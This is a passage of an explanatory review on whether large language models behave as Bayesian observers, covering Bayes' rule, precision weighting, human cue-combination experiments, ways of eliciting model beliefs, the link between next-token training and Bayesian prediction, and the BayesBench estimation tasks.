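# Whether language models act as Bayesian observers when conditions change

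## What it means to act as a Bayesian observer

A Bayesian observer is an estimator that combines what it expected with what it sees, and gives each more weight the more reliable it is. The name comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem on how probabilities should change when evidence arrives. Psychologists have long used the idea to describe how people judge lengths, distances and durations, and researchers now apply it to large language models (LLMs). An LLM that acted as a Bayesian observer would rely more on its expectations when an image is blurry and less when evidence is plentiful. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs do this, and about whether scale and ordinary training, which consists mainly of predicting the next piece of text, are enough to produce it. They disagree partly because they use "Bayesian", "belief" and "without instruction" to mean different things.

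Calling a system a Bayesian observer describes its behaviour, and the system need not carry out the Bayesian calculation internally. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the differences between the model's predictions and the system's behaviour show what still needs explaining.

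### Bayes' rule and precision weighting

Bayes' rule connects three quantities. The prior is the belief before the evidence, the likelihood is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and the posterior is the belief after the evidence. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood. With two hypotheses the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

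posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* describes a standard laboratory task with two urns of green and yellow marbles. The experimenter picks urn A with probability 0.4 or urn B with probability 0.6, draws a marble, and asks how probable it is that the marble came from A. If three quarters of the marbles in A and one quarter of those in B are green, a green marble is three times as probable from A. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds, regardless of the order in which the pieces arrive.

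Many estimates concern a quantity on a continuous scale. If the prior and the measurement noise both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = w × prior mean + (1 − w) × measurement

w = prior precision ÷ (prior precision + measurement precision)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a source that scatters less gets more weight. The prior weight, w, is the share of the estimate that comes from the prior rather than the current measurement.

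Suppose an observer has to locate a mark on a line that runs from 0 to 1. Earlier marks clustered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the current measurement is 0.8, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both precisions are 100, so the prior weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.65. If the picture is then blurred so that the measurement is still 0.8 but its standard deviation doubles to 0.2, its precision drops to 25, the prior weight rises to 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, and the estimate moves back toward 0.5, to 0.56.

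An estimate of 0.65 is too low if the mark is really at 0.8. But as *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* explains, leaning towards the mean introduces a systematic error while making the estimates more precise, so the total error over many trials can fall. With the numbers above and no blur, the average squared error is 0.01 for the measurement alone and 0.005 for the weighted average.

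### The human experiments

Psychologists knew of the bias well before anyone explained it in Bayesian terms. Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, calls it the regression effect; other names are regression to the mean, central tendency and Vierordt's law. People overestimate the small items in a set and underestimate the large ones, so their estimate of an item depends on the set it appears in. In *Temporal context shapes multicue integration in auditory time-to-contact judgments*, listeners estimated how long a moving sound source would take to arrive. In the fast condition, their estimates rose by only 0.43 seconds for each additional second of actual arrival time when they had motion cues alone, and by 0.58 seconds when they also had information about duration. The weighted average predicts this pattern, because the slope should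 equal one minus the weight on the prior, and better information should lower that weight. *The Bayesian brain* reviews experiments that made the information worse, in which shorter presentations, added noise, or a delay before the answer all strengthened the pull towards the mean.

Other work tests how people combine cues that arrive together. In the experiment usually cited, from 2002, people judged the height of a ridge of about 55 millimetres that they could see, feel, or both. The experimenters first measured the smallest height difference each person could reliably detect with one sense. This threshold was about 8.5% of the height by touch, and by sight it ranged from 4% with a clear picture to 20% with heavy visual noise. If people weight each sense by its precision, sight should get about 82% of the weight when the picture is clear and about 15% when it is noisiest. The experimenters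 made the seen and felt heights differ by a few millimetres, and people's judgments fell close to these predictions. People also told heights apart more finely with both senses than with either alone. The noise level varied at random from trial to trial, so people must have reset the weights within the one second that each ridge was presented. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) extended the result to two cues within touch, testing it against the alternatives that people use only the better cue or take a plain average.

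People do not always act as Bayesian observers, which matters when a study calls a model's behaviour "human-like". In a task with virtual objects, Kirsch and Kunde (2019, *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*) found that people's judgments matched the optimal model qualitatively but differed from it systematically in magnitude. In the urn task, people revise their estimates in the right direction but by too little. In the size-weight illusion, people judge the smaller of two equally heavy objects to be heavier, the opposite of what an expectation that bigger things weigh more would produce.

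### From people to language models

For an LLM, the prompt is the counterpart of a run of trials. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as the ability to pick up new patterns from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. A prior can therefore come from earlier examples in the same prompt or from training. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) put these two sources in conflict by using variable names that suggested one relation between quantities and up to 20 examples that contradicted it. A Bayesian observer with a prior based on the names described how predictions changed in four models, including Qwen3.5-397B, but not in DeepSeek-V3.2.

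A base model is trained only to predict text. Further training to follow requests produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use in chatbots, and training to write out intermediate steps before answering produces a reasoning model. These later stages can distort the model's probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but worsened calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, were well calibrated on question answering when they answered directly. Both instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and written-out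 reasoning broke this calibration. Results from base models may therefore not apply to the chatbots built on them.

### Three standards

Studies that call a model Bayesian, or deny that it is, apply at least three different standards.

A model is coherent if its probabilities agree with one another, whether or not they fit the world. Its probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to one, and its posterior must follow from its prior and likelihoods. The classic argument for coherence is that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, when exactly one must occur, would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return 1. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgments systematically violate such identities, in a pattern that resembles people's.

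Posterior accuracy is how close a model's belief is to the correct posterior in a problem where the experimenter has fixed the prior and the likelihoods. Researchers often measure it with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

A Bayes-consistent shift is a change in an estimate, of any size, in the direction Bayes' rule requires when conditions change. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) use this standard in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, which introduces the psychophysics BayesBench, a set of estimation tests modelled on those used with humans. They score only whether the weight on the prior moves in the right direction, because the correct size of the move depends on how noisy each model's perception is.

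In the urn example, a model can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a model puts the probability of urn A at 40% before the draw and at 50% after a green marble, when the correct answer is 67%. The shift is Bayes-consistent, but the posterior is inaccurate. If the model also puts the chance of green at 60% for urn A and 40% for urn B, its likelihood ratio is 1.5 and its posterior odds should be 1 to 1, so its answer of 50% is coherent. Its only mistake is about what the urns contain. Another model might correctly answer 67% for urn A and then, in a fresh conversation, give 45% for urn B. Its first answer is accurate, but the two probabilities add up to 112%, which leaves the model open to a Dutch book.

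Published results split in the same way. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models of up to about 15 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The smallest and largest models in each family updated in the direction that their own probabilities required in 64% to 76% of cases. The slope of actual against required updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where a perfect updater would have a slope of 1. Their main score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), is the correlation between actual and required updates. It does not measure this shortfall, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1.

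*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested how 15 newer model set-ups, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, changed their probabilities after reading a single sentence that made an everyday hypothesis more or less likely. All 15 moved their probabilities in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Jhang does not say whether these changes were too large or too small, because the human annotations record only whether the probability should rise or fall.

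*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) illustrates how a model can be coherent without being accurate. When Gemma-4-31B-it gave all its forecasts within one dialogue, they were incoherent in only one of 30 scenarios. But on an invented protein-classification problem with a known answer, the same model with its reasoning mode off strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and Gemma's reasoning mode was on for the coherence test. Coherence also dropped when the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, with violation rates above 50% for almost every combination of model and coherence rule.

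### How researchers read a belief off a model

Each standard presupposes that a model has beliefs to inspect. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates that a researcher elicits from it, without assuming anything about inner states. Under this definition, the choice of elicitation method matters a good deal.

One method uses the probability that an LLM assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Imran and colleagues used the probability of "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is" as the prior. The posterior was the same probability once the text had mentioned a preference for reading social observers, and the likelihood was the probability of that preference in a text that had already named Austen. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) favours direct access to such probabilities because samples make it hard to separate a belief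 from an accident of sampling. However, the probability of a string of words may not be the belief on which a model would act, and Imran and colleagues leave this question open.

Researchers can also ask a model to state its probabilities. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models stated priors, likelihoods and posteriors, and the researchers compared each stated posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Stated probabilities tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of extreme answers fell by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. The size of the update also changed, by −13.7 to +0.5 points, which can be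 large relative to total updates of 16 to 29 points.

A third route is to ask the model the same question many times and treat the spread of answers as its belief. The result can differ greatly from a distribution the model states directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times for a single destination for flights out of Indianapolis and got two different answers, while a single request for a full distribution produced 35 destinations. Ma and colleagues also use repeated estimates, but they fit the weighted-average formula to a model's answers over many trials to obtain the prior weight, without ever asking for a probability.

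No method of measuring a language model's confidence is generally accepted. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, and shows that which is better can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers.

A model's decisions can help check whether the probabilities it states reflect its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a clinical decision in another. If the stated probability captured all the information a model used, its decisions would add no information about the patient's true condition. They did add some, though little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 different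 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. A single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers of highly capable models well, but those of weaker models much less reliably. A probability stated by a strong model is therefore reasonable evidence of the belief behind its choices. It doesn't show that the belief is correct, since, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a decision maker can sincerely hold an inaccurate belief.

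### Four meanings of "without explicit instruction"

The neuroscientist Stefan Glasauer explains in Medical Xpress' *How experience may lead to misperception* (2015) that, in people, the learning behind the regression effect is unconscious and needs no feedback. Claims that LLMs behave as Bayesian observers "without explicit training or instruction" suggest a comparison with this human learning, but the phrase is ambiguous when applied to a model.

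Acting as a Bayesian observer can mean doing so without a prompt that asks for it. The psychophysics BayesBench meets this condition only in part, because one of the five manipulations behind its consistency score is a prompt to "behave like a Bayesian observer". It can also mean doing so without having been trained on examples of Bayesian updating. This is hard to establish for commercial models with undisclosed training data. Ordinary web text surely includes statistics exercises, so in practice this second condition rules out only deliberate teaching.

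The phrase can also mean that the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Ma and colleagues asked nine models to give only the number, but they could not switch reasoning off completely in GPT-5 Mini, and they attribute its near-perfect results on text descriptions of mazes to the reasoning that remained. A third meaning is that the model has no tools, such as a Python interpreter to compute the posterior. A reasoning model with an interpreter may apply Bayes' rule without being prompted, but its success would be poor evidence that next-word prediction alone produces a Bayesian observer.

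### The main views

Ma and colleagues hold that Bayes-consistent behaviour emerges in capable models. Nakkiran and colleagues distinguish two senses of "emerges" that apply here. A regularity can arise as a by-product of ordinary training, or it can appear as models get larger.

Others hold that LLMs fail basic tests of Bayesian learning. *From Drift to Coherence* cites violations of the martingale property, which requires that a model's forecast stay the same on average when the model fills in missing data itself. Bayesian learners must satisfy this property when the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, as with flips of one coin.

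A third view is that models update sensibly, but as if the world were always changing. On this view, they give old evidence less weight, much like a Kalman filter, a Bayesian method for tracking a moving target.

Sceptics suspect that simpler procedures could explain behaviour that looks Bayesian. A rule that always moves an answer a fifth of the way towards a fixed middle value reproduces regression to the mean without taking uncertainty into account, and when conditions stay the same, its answers can be indistinguishable from a Bayesian observer's. They differ when the image blurs, because a Bayesian observer then moves its answer further towards the middle value, while the rule still moves it a fifth of the way.

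## Why predicting the next word could produce Bayesian estimates

The argument that language models need not be taught Bayesian behaviour is based on the score that training minimises. During pretraining, this score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was zero. If the text comes from many hidden sources, a Bayesian observer's forecasts have the lowest average log loss.

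### From log loss to Bayes' rule

Suppose half the documents in a corpus record flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, and the other half record flips of a fair coin. The documents don't identify the coin. A model has read three heads and must predict the fourth flip.

The biased coin produces three heads with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the fair coin with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Both coins were equally probable beforehand, so the posterior probability of the biased coin is 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85. The best forecast averages what the two coins would do, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

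0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84

This average is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation once the uncertainty about its source has been taken into account.

Counting gives the same number. Out of 2,000 such documents, about 854 begin with three heads, 729 from the biased coin and 125 from the fair one. The fourth flip is also heads in about 719 of them, and 719 ÷ 854 = 0.84. A model that has learned only how often heads follows three heads therefore makes the Bayesian forecast without representing either coin.

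Log loss favours this forecast over every other. On documents that begin with three heads, a forecast of 0.84 costs 0.63 bits on average. A forecast of 0.9, which treats the biased coin as certain, costs 0.65 bits, and a forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit. In general:

expected log loss of a model = expected log loss of the posterior predictive + expected KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the model's forecast

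The KL divergence is positive unless the two forecasts are identical, so the posterior predictive is the unique optimum for any number of sources, any prior and any kind of token. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early general account of this result, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) derives it in a few lines. The training data need not include labels for the hidden sources or examples of Bayesian updating.

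For three flips, a lookup table is enough, because there are only eight possible sequences. For 30 flips there are more than a billion, and no table built from a few thousand documents could cover them. A model that still forecasts well must reduce the history to a summary it can reuse for other histories. With coins, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) describe Bayesian prediction in general as summarizing the history, then applying a rule that turns the summary into a forecast. They hypothesize that in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, the attention mechanism collects the summary and other layers learn the rule.

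### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this reasoning to explain why GPT-3 could learn from lists of examples although nobody had trained it to. For instance, given the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continued with "Polish".

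In their model of text, each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", drawn from a prior. The concept sets the probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the whole document. This process moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. To predict the later sentences well, a language model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. At test time, the same inference identifies the concept that the examples in a prompt share.

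Suppose each example is, on average, half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one. After ten examples, the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. The posterior concentrates on the right concept exponentially fast, and the forecast comes to match that concept's forecast.

Prompts differ from training documents, which makes the concept harder to infer. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is improbable under any concept. The main theorem applies when the information each example carries about the concept exceeds the error these jumps introduce. The model's top answer then approaches the lowest possible error rate as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they carry more information per jump.

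The other assumptions are strong. The prompt's concept must be among those in the pretraining data, and the separators between examples must not strongly favour a wrong concept. Under the prompt's concept, every hidden state must be able to follow every other. Finally, the language model must fit the pretraining distribution exactly, which assumes that training has reached the optimum. Even then, the theorem concerns only which answer is most probable, so a model could satisfy its conclusion while giving that answer far too much or too little probability.

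To test the idea without the exact-fit assumption, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but more examples did not help when the training data contained a single concept. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions between tokens, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The networks therefore needed documents with a consistent hidden concept, not just varied text, and they could apply only concepts from their training data.

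Two results fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%, and an LSTM with fewer parameters reached 96%. Average loss on documents evidently does not determine how accurate a network is on prompts. Accuracy also varied by 10% to 40% with the order of the same four examples. Order can matter in a hidden Markov model, so an ideal observer might show some of this effect too. Finding out how much of it is the network's error requires comparing the network's predictions with an exact posterior.

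### Small networks with a known prior

Researchers who generate the training data know the prior and can often compute the posterior. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned this approach into a practical method called prior-data fitted networks. The researchers repeatedly drew an artificial dataset from a chosen prior, hid some of its values, and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest. The trained network can then make predictions for a new dataset in a single pass.

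They tested the method on Gaussian processes, a standard family of priors over smooth curves for which the exact answer is known. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. No exact formula existed when the smoothness and other settings of the curves were also uncertain. In that case, the network came closer to the true posterior predictive distribution than two standard approximations did, and it was at least 200 times faster.

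A posterior predictive covers only the next observation. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the full posterior over a model's hidden quantities, such as all the coefficients of a regression. They trained a separate transformer for each statistical model, using artificial datasets paired with their hidden quantities. They then tested how well a classifier could distinguish the transformer's samples from reference samples, which came from an exact formula or a slow but accurate simulation. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

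On 50 synthetic datasets, the network scored 0.57 (lower is better) for factor analysis, a method that explains many variables by a few hidden ones, while the best of the faster conventional approximations scored 0.99. For regression models, the network scored 0.66 and the best approximation 0.71. The network also did better on this measure on 17 real datasets, though not on every other measure. Its accuracy fell as the test data moved further from the training distribution. Reuter and colleagues trained their networks by flow matching, a technique from image generation, rather than by next-token prediction. Their results therefore show that transformers can represent full posteriors, but not that next-token prediction leads them to do so.

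*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used tasks closer to language modelling. In one, each sequence revealed a new random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. The correct forecast for a new input spreads probability evenly over the outputs not yet used. The entropy of a forecast measures this spread, and a transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct entropy on average. However, a network could do this by following a simple rule, crossing out used outputs, without anything resembling a general form of Bayesian updating.

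Their task with a hidden Markov model is more demanding. Each sequence began with a description of a new process with five hidden states, and the network had to revise its forecast after every observation, allowing for the chance that the state had changed. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the trained length, 20 steps. It grew to 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. A network can therefore be accurate at the trained length and still fail on longer sequences.

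Feder and Urbanke studied sources in which evidence about one token also informs predictions about others, as it does in language. They compared transformers with the exact Bayesian predictor for the training distribution. They first trained one small transformer on coins with a heads probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally probable. Over 256 flips of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, exact Bayesian prediction with the two-coin prior should have a total log loss 2.290 bits lower than with the uniform prior. The measured difference between the two transformers was 2.293 bits.

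A harder source used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values that evolved independently. The code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, and there were about 259 million possible codes. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source's parameters. For two-layer transformers, this gap was 0.134 to 0.143 bits, slightly worse than for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. For eight-layer transformers with more training, it was 0.040 bits. The larger networks evidently used the hidden structure, but size and training changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

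The networks also generalised across contexts when the data supported it. When a token first appeared in a sequence, the sequence contained no examples of what tends to follow it. In one family of sources, the transitions after other tokens helped predict what would come next, and eight-layer transformers used them to stay within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian forecast. In another family, those transitions were uninformative, and the transformers gave almost equal probability to every symbol. This is strong evidence that next-token training can produce Bayesian forecasts from structured data, although the networks had at most 26 million parameters and vocabularies of at most 64 symbols.

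### The optimum and what training reaches

The derivation identifies the best possible predictor but does not show that a given network will become it. According to Genewein and colleagues, a network will do so only if some setting of its weights reproduces the Bayesian forecasts and training finds that setting. They also prove that a model without memory of earlier tokens cannot in general meet the first condition, whatever its size, because the posterior depends on those tokens.

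The comparison of architectures by Agarwal and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained transformers, LSTMs, Mamba and a multilayer perceptron with the same objective. Mamba is a newer network that reads step by step, like an LSTM, but chooses what to retain. A multilayer perceptron has no mechanism for handling sequences. The recall task required a network to retrieve one of several stored pairs on demand.

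| Network | Matching task, error in bits | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Recall task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The LSTM was as good as the others at crossing out used outputs and failed when its beliefs had to follow a changing state. The Bayesian optimum was the same for all four networks, and only some came near it. (The transformer in this comparison was a different one from the transformer with the 0.000075-bit error.)

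Transformers can fail too. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) showed networks input-output pairs from a function on 16 items. Half the functions were rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap around at 16, and the rest were arbitrary one-to-one matchings. A Bayesian observer would put the probability of a rotation at 50% after one pair, 94% after two that fit the same rotation, and 99.5% after three. With ordinary numbers as tokens, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this to within 0.12 bits, although in the run they describe it made no progress for the first 80,000 training steps.

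The researchers then gave the items new symbols in every sequence, with a header that stated their order. Relabelling does not change the correct posterior, but the network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters also failed. With new symbols that stayed fixed throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. The networks thus failed because they did not learn an arithmetic step during training. When the task could be solved by matching symbols without arithmetic, a small transformer came within 0.01 bits of the optimum even with changing symbols.

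Real training data are also finite. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the loss on a finite set of sequences is lowest for a model that reproduces the frequencies of exactly those sequences. A network with enough capacity could therefore lower its training loss by memorising the sequences instead of learning the sources that generated them. Whether it does so depends partly on how varied the training tasks are.

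Language models have billions of parameters and are trained on far more varied data than these networks. Nobody knows the distribution behind their training text, so nobody can measure their distance from the optimum in the same way. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues list limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why large models may fall short. They expect better models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal. That is a reasonable reading of the theory for base models, but the derivation does not cover instruction tuning or reasoning training, which have other objectives.

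### Bayesian relative to which prior

The best forecast depends on the prior in the training data. After three heads, the correct probability of another head is 0.84 if the corpus contains equal numbers of fair coins and coins with a bias of 0.9. It is 0.80 if every bias is equally probable, and 0.79 if the corpus contains equal numbers of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Networks trained on these three corpora could give different forecasts and all be perfectly Bayesian, so an experimenter who scored them against only one of these priors would wrongly mark down the other two.

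A language model's prior comes from its training corpus, and it can affect the model's answers even where an experimenter would consider it irrelevant. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Favouring common numbers is sensible when the count is uncertain, but in this test the list fully determined the answer.

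More evidence cannot correct a Bayesian predictor whose prior excludes the truth. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on symbols that stood for pairs of independent values under a fixed code, then shuffled the symbols without signaling the change. The exact Bayesian predictor could consider only explanations that used the old code, so its predicted excess loss was 2.24 bits per token even with unlimited evidence. After 1,024 tokens, its excess loss was 2.30 bits per token and the transformer's was 2.31. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to behave the same way on text unlike their training data, but they did not test this.

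A prompt can change a model's predictions, within limits. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on flips of coins, with every bias equally likely, and searched for the prefix that best adapted the networks to a new task without changing their weights. The prefixes could contain arbitrary numerical vectors, which can steer a network more strongly than ordinary tokens. Six such vectors were enough for near-optimal predictions about a single coin with bias 0.2. No prefix worked for an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, even with 25 vectors, but retraining the weights did work.

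Bayes' rule explains the difference. With this prior, coin flips concentrate the posterior around one bias, and no sequence of flips can produce separate peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. An experimenter therefore cannot always use examples to give a model a two-peaked prior. A description in words may work better, provided that the model's training taught it to use such descriptions.

Networks can also learn from their training data how likely conditions are to change. In 2023, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on flips of coins whose bias jumped at unmarked moments. An LSTM matched the optimal predictor for these data, which stops relying on old flips after a probable jump. If tested on a coin whose bias never changes, such a network would seem to discard flips that were still useful. Documents often change topic without notice, so a language model that discounts old evidence may have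 learned to do so from its training data.

This dependence on the prior makes the general claim hard to refute, since a suitable prior can explain almost any single forecast. A convincing test must use either a known prior, as in the small-network experiments, or a condition that holds under every prior, such as the martingale property for exchangeable data.

### When the reliability of the evidence varies

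Next-token training rewards a model for giving noisy evidence less weight only if the noise varied in the training data. In the earlier example of a mark on a line, the prior and the unblurred measurement both had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the best estimate was halfway between them. If every training measurement had that same noise, a model that always guessed halfway would achieve the lowest possible loss.

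Now suppose that in some training examples the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2. For these, going halfway gives an average squared error of 0.0125. Raising the prior weight to 0.8 reduces it to 0.008. Training now favours a network that adjusts the prior weight to the noise level, as long as something in the input reveals that level.

Regression experiments show that transformers can learn to weight the prior and the data correctly. In ridge regression, a penalty pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero, and the optimal penalty grows with the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) varied both variances and found that the penalty best describing a transformer's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one at every setting. The transformer therefore relied more on the prior when the data were noisier. *Transformers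 as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a single transformer can come close to the Bayesian optimum across a mixture of noise levels, but it does not prove that training on ordinary text will produce such a transformer.

Identifying the source should also take longer when the data are noisy. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) used data from three families of functions, one linear and two nonlinear, at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With more noise, the exact posterior needed more examples to rule out the wrong families. The transformer behaved qualitatively like the Bayesian predictor, and its accuracy quickly approached that of a Bayesian predictor that was given the correct family.

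In these experiments, the scatter of the examples can show how noisy the data are. But a model has to learn what a blurred image or a vague description implies about reliability. If blur never accompanied less reliable measurements in training, a Bayesian observer with the training prior would ignore it when estimating noise.

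## Estimation experiments in which capable models shift as Bayes' rule says

Nobody can check a commercial language model against an exact posterior, because its prior is unknown. Researchers can still study it as psychologists study people, by changing the conditions and working out from the answers how much it relies on expectation. Ma and colleagues applied this method to nine models in the psychophysics BayesBench, and their results are the main behavioural evidence that Bayesian estimation can emerge without training aimed at it. (*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is an unrelated, multi-turn benchmark of the same name, which tracks a model's beliefs over a conversation.)

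### Tasks and procedure

In the marker task, the models estimated the position of a red marker on a line as a number from 0 to 1. In the line-ratio task, they estimated the length of the shorter of two lines as a fraction of the longer. In the maze task, they followed a winding path that never crossed itself and estimated the straight-line distance between its ends. In the duration task, they read part of a meeting transcript and estimated how long the conversation lasted.

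The first three tasks came as images, as text, or as both together. In the text versions, keyboard characters represented the lines, with a 0 in place of the marker, and a written description replaced the maze. The duration task had only a text version, so the results on blurred images and on combining sources exclude it.

Each task had three sessions, with short, medium and long values. Their ranges overlapped, and every value within a range was equally likely. A value in both the short and medium ranges is high for the first and low for the second, so an observer that has learned the range should give it a lower estimate in the short session. A model could learn the range from the prompt, which contained a rolling record of earlier stimuli and the model's own answers.

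The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. Only GPT-5 Mini did any reasoning, and it ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy as a normalised error, the model's typical error divided by the typical error from always guessing the middle of the range. On this measure, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about as well as human volunteers or better. Most models estimated better from text than from images, except in the maze task, where the written description was long.

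In the line-ratio task, Llama 4 Maverick's answers also showed the regression to the mean familiar from human experiments.

### The fitted observers

Ma and colleagues fitted three main kinds of observer to the answers. The linear observer is a straight line:

estimate = a × stimulus + b

The static Bayesian observer is the precision-weighted average described earlier, with the stimulus as the measurement and a prior that stays fixed.

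The third, the sequential Bayesian observer, is a Kalman filter. It uses its estimate from one trial as the prior for the next, after adding a little variance in case the true value has changed. Suppose its prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, and it measures 0.8 with the same variance. Its estimate moves halfway, to 0.65, and the variance falls to 0.005. If it adds 0.005 back before each new trial, its estimate will move halfway to the new measurement every time. The current stimulus then has a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

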